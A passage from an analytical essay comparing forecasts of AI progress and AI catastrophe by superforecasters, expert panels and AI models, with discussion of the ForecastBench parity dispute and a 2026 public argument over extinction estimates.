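As of December 2026, Bostrom doesn't appear to have done so. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him as saying that the world seems to be "on the track towards" AGI. NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) reported his view that AI agents had attained human-like consciousness for all practical purposes. But consciousness doesn't imply general ability, since an animal can be conscious without having much of it. The answer will also depend on what Bostrom means by AGI. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*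 that the term's meaning has shifted since it was confined to technical papers.

The superforecasters' 1% already looks much too low, given how capable AI agents have become. If Bostrom affirms AGI in time, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99 to 91). Either result will mostly be about how fast AI is progressing, so it will be closely related to the results on the four benchmarks.

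Some of the other questions can't show which group forecast better, because the two groups gave similar answers. Both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, for instance. The questions about how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of the US economy comes from software and information services are more useful. They would start to test forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory, which the critic of superforecasters had found missing from their record.

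## The 2026 forecasts by superforecasters, experts and AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks superforecasters about AI regularly, so we can see whether they have changed their minds without waiting until 2030. In June 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions every month and should continue until 2028. At launch the panel had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The largest group of experts works on AI policy, and the rest are computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry. Members give numerical forecasts with written reasons, and the institute usually reports the results for experts, superforecasters and the public side by side.

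The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters on the panel tend to expect similar progress, but that people who give similar numbers can have very different reasons. For example, some think the rush to build data centres is a bubble, while others expect AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring anyone.

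### Superforecasters expect more from AI than they did

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The answers use a scale from Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average level that people expected, among those who answered both times:

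| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. This is consistent with superforecasters having underestimated AI and then catching up. It doesn't show that they had been ignorant, because AI improved a great deal in those nine months and good forecasters respond to new evidence. Most people moved very little, with 74% staying within one level of their first answer.

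These changes concern AI's impact, not the date of AGI. The median expert expected that by 2050 most LEAP members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. LEAP's experts have much longer timelines than Eli Lifland, whose median date for a more demanding kind of AI is 2035.

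### Catastrophe in slow and rapid worlds

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Like the 2022 tournament, it asked about a disaster that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' forecasts assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forecasts in the middle row, which assume neither scenario, come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

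| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In these forecasts, a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and a catastrophe by 2030 is more than twelve times as likely. LEAP's panelists were asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so their answer of 23% for the rapid scenario isn't the probability that it will happen. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose it and someone who is 51% sure of this would both answer "30%". LEAP's first report seemed to present the 23% as a probability, and the institute corrected the wording after a reader noticed the problem.

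Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. They also disagreed about how much of the total danger comes from AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were also large. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of global catastrophe to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

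The experts' 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure came from about 30 volunteers in a tournament whose experts often had ties to effective altruism. Hundreds of people, including many economists and professors, fill in LEAP's monthly survey. Its question is also about catastrophes that AI directly causes, so someone might leave out a nuclear war in which AI played only a part.

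The comparison is even harder for superforecasters, because the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for global catastrophe. It therefore doesn't show whether the old gap between superforecasters (2.13%) and experts (12%) has narrowed. But it does include both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such a disaster happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, which implies overall probabilities of 35% and 31% by that date. The most common expectation was that AI would introduce errors into critical infrastructure or take part in cyberattacks.

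People who give such a disaster a 70% chance haven't dismissed AI as hype. But forecasters can easily agree about the chance of 50 deaths and still disagree about the chance of 800 million. The superforecasters who reviewed Joe Carlsmith's argument also accepted that dangerous AI was likely, but doubted that people would fail to contain it.

The panel's answers on regulation are relevant to that doubt. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast, because Anthropic had already released the models. It shows that a government can act quickly, but not whether governments could stop a misaligned system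 that was already causing harm.

### Four models and a median

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models on a website called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The site uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

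On 10 September the models put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These forecasts imply that the average risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, at about 0.28 percentage points a year, and less than half that between 2050 and 2100.

For 2050, the models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, but Opus 5's answer is at most a third of the one from Anthropic's other model.

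With so few models, the headline median can change when a new model replaces an old one. For example, four forecasts of 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5% have a median of 6.0%. If a new model's forecast of 7.2% replaced the lowest, the median would rise to 7.1%, even though the danger had not changed. The institute also publishes each model's forecasts, so readers can check for this.

The models are more worried than LEAP's experts, and the comparison with catastrophes from any cause shows where the difference comes from:

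| Median estimate | AI, by 2050 | Any cause, by 2050 | AI, by 2100 | Any cause, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts | 2% | 4.2% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's models | 6% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 19% |

Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.2% for the experts and 2.5% for the models by 2050. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts and the models seem to agree fairly closely about wars, pandemics and everything else, and to disagree about AI. The models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are higher than those the experts gave for the rapid scenario.

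AIRO also includes questions about AI disempowering humanity, which the 2022 tournament left out, and about smaller harms, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford sees an advantage in asking about smaller harms, because people can observe the outcomes and might learn something about the larger risks. Three of the four models could be right about a billion deaths without anyone knowing for decades, but if a model keeps predicting too much or too little damage from cyberattacks, people will soon notice.

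### What parity on ForecastBench means

The institute trusts such forecasts mainly because AI has caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own forecasting test. Epoch AI explains that the test asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. The test generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already put a probability on the event.

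AI models improved quickly at forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* came out, superforecasters were still ahead. Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

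"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute found that the results for Cassi's system were easily compatible with equal accuracy (p = 0.41), but such results can also be compatible with a small lead for either side. The institute says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

Good Judgment objected strongly. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of its points are good. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise them. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* also quotes the institute confirming that today's models answer none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute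 agrees that this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

One reader complained that the test also gives humans an advantage, because it compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters.

In February 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the test by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many who gave early dates thought a win would mean little. Developers can enter many systems, and one respondent noted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, likewise concludes that nobody has tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out luck or leaked answers.

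Good Judgment's most important objection for AI risk is that models can copy market prices. On market questions, the test can show a model the current price, and forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster had beaten the price they were shown. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 25 in every 500 forecasters who were no better than the market would appear to beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the market.

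So a forecaster can rank at the top on market questions by staying very close to someone else's good estimate. No such estimate exists for AI catastrophe by 2100, and a model that sticks to published opinion on that question will be only as accurate as that opinion.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on it. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Their advantage was fairly small, since a forecast of 92% for something that happens has a squared error of only 0.0064.

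There are other reasons not to apply the July result to AIRO. The systems that reached parity aren't the four models behind AIRO's figures, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. In the same paper, Alexander (2026) reports that the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them. Researchers there thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. AIRO also asks the models conditional questions. When each model assumes that AI's capabilities in six months will be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, which deserves less trust than the headline figure.

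Alexander thinks forecasting is least reliable on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, he writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. In November, AI played a role in proving one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which adds to the superforecasters' earlier errors about AI progress. If AI forecasters share this weakness, they will tend to underestimate how soon powerful systems will arrive, though not necessarily how dangerous those systems will be.

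Even if the models matched superforecasters completely, they would have a record only on questions that resolve fairly soon, as superforecasters already do. In 2022, superforecasters gave a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 that was about a sixth of AIRO's. Some of that difference must come from four years of news about AI, but it also suggests that forecasters who are equally skilled on short-term questions can give different estimates for the end of the century.

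### Whether the models add another opinion

The models' training text presumably includes Carlsmith's report, the tournament's results and years of argument on the EA Forum. When a model answers 6%, it may have weighed those arguments well, or it may have produced a number near the middle of published estimates. The models aren't simply repeating LEAP, because their figure for 2050 is three times the experts'. But 5% and 10% are among the most common estimates of AI risk, so one would expect a model trained on published estimates to give an answer between them.

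These models have seen the arguments for expecting AI catastrophe, and have probably processed more of them than any superforecaster. Their figures are therefore mild evidence against the idea that everyone who knows the arguments ends up with a very high estimate. The evidence is only mild because a model that can summarize an argument sensibly may still misjudge its strength, and ForecastBench mostly doesn't test how well models judge arguments on subjects like this.

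The four models aren't independent forecasters either, because they come from two companies, which probably trained them on much of the same text. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The companies also train their models in how to talk about AI risk, which could push the forecasts in either direction.

Researchers could test how much the models copy published estimates by showing one instance of a model the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, showing another instance a figure of 25%, and comparing the answers. A more expensive test would be to train a model on text without any published estimates of AI risk. If that model still gave about 6% for a catastrophe by 2050, the figure would look much more like an independent judgment.

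AIRO is probably more useful for tracking changes in the risk than for determining how high it is. If the same four models double their estimates after an accident, the increase is some evidence of how serious the accident was, even if the original estimates were wrong. Harford, writing soon after the launch, gave the models' estimate for 2050 as less than 5%, compared with 6% on 10 September, so any quoted estimate needs a date.

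### The dispute of September 2026

AIRO appeared during a public argument about these numbers. Evan Hubinger had started it on 8 September by estimating the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Others supported the warning, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

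Forecasters' estimates for the same period are far lower. If AIRO's risk is spread evenly between 2030 and 2050, its models give about a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by September 2036. The same calculation gives 0.8% for LEAP's experts. Hubinger's estimate for a much worse outcome was at least five times the models' figure, so the different definitions can't explain this gap and in fact make it wider.

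News coverage mostly compared Hubinger with other well-known people in AI. *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (Scribner, 2026) gives estimates of the chance of doom ranging from 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company. These people are famous for their work on AI or their opinions about it, not for accurate forecasting.

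The article also reported a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas. Much of the gap between these figures and LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophic". LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it happened. Multiplying those gives about 16%, which isn't far from the survey's figures.

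The institute itself made a similar mistake when it announced AIRO. It described Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, though he had described a broader outcome.

Several critics rejected all such numbers, high or low. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. He accepted that people can use probabilities to compare their beliefs, but thought the public would take a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert measurement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She cited the 2022 tournament, where answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and argued that combining them just turns many baseless numbers into one.

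The range is a poor measure of disagreement, because a single person at each end can produce it. Shendruk's argument would also discredit superforecasters' hunches about world events, which had no formula behind them either but turned out to be well calibrated. Her argument is stronger for extinction, where nobody can check the forecasts, but it applies to an estimate of 0.38% as much as to one of 10%.

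Harford was one of the few to set forecasters' figures beside Hubinger's. He reported AIRO's estimates but doubted that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a conversation about AI. He described planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have saved them. Similarly, a donor or minister who knows that the risk is 2% still doesn't know which dangers to prepare for.

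The argument continued in November, when Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacked Alexander for putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate for money, and Pinker had refused because he thought competitive debates were a poor way to find the truth. Alexander is enthusiastic about AI forecasters, but his own estimate is well above what AIRO's models give even for a smaller disaster by 2100. He thinks forecasters keep underestimating AI, which gives him a reason to go higher than they do but doesn't establish how much higher.

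Another estimate from that month will be easier to check. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as putting the chance that misaligned AI will disrupt normal life within a year at "maybe 20%", whether because people are dead or enslaved or through side effects such as a major war. AIRO's models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity within 12 months at 0.01%. The events differ, since a war could disrupt most people's lives while killing far less than a tenth of humanity. But if even one in twenty of the disruptions Shlegeris describes were that deadly, his estimate would imply a 1% chance, a hundred times the models' figure.

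If life is still normal in November 2027, people who had given equal credence to his forecast of 20% and a forecast of 0.01% for the same event should favour the lower one by about 5 to 4 (0.9999 / 0.8).
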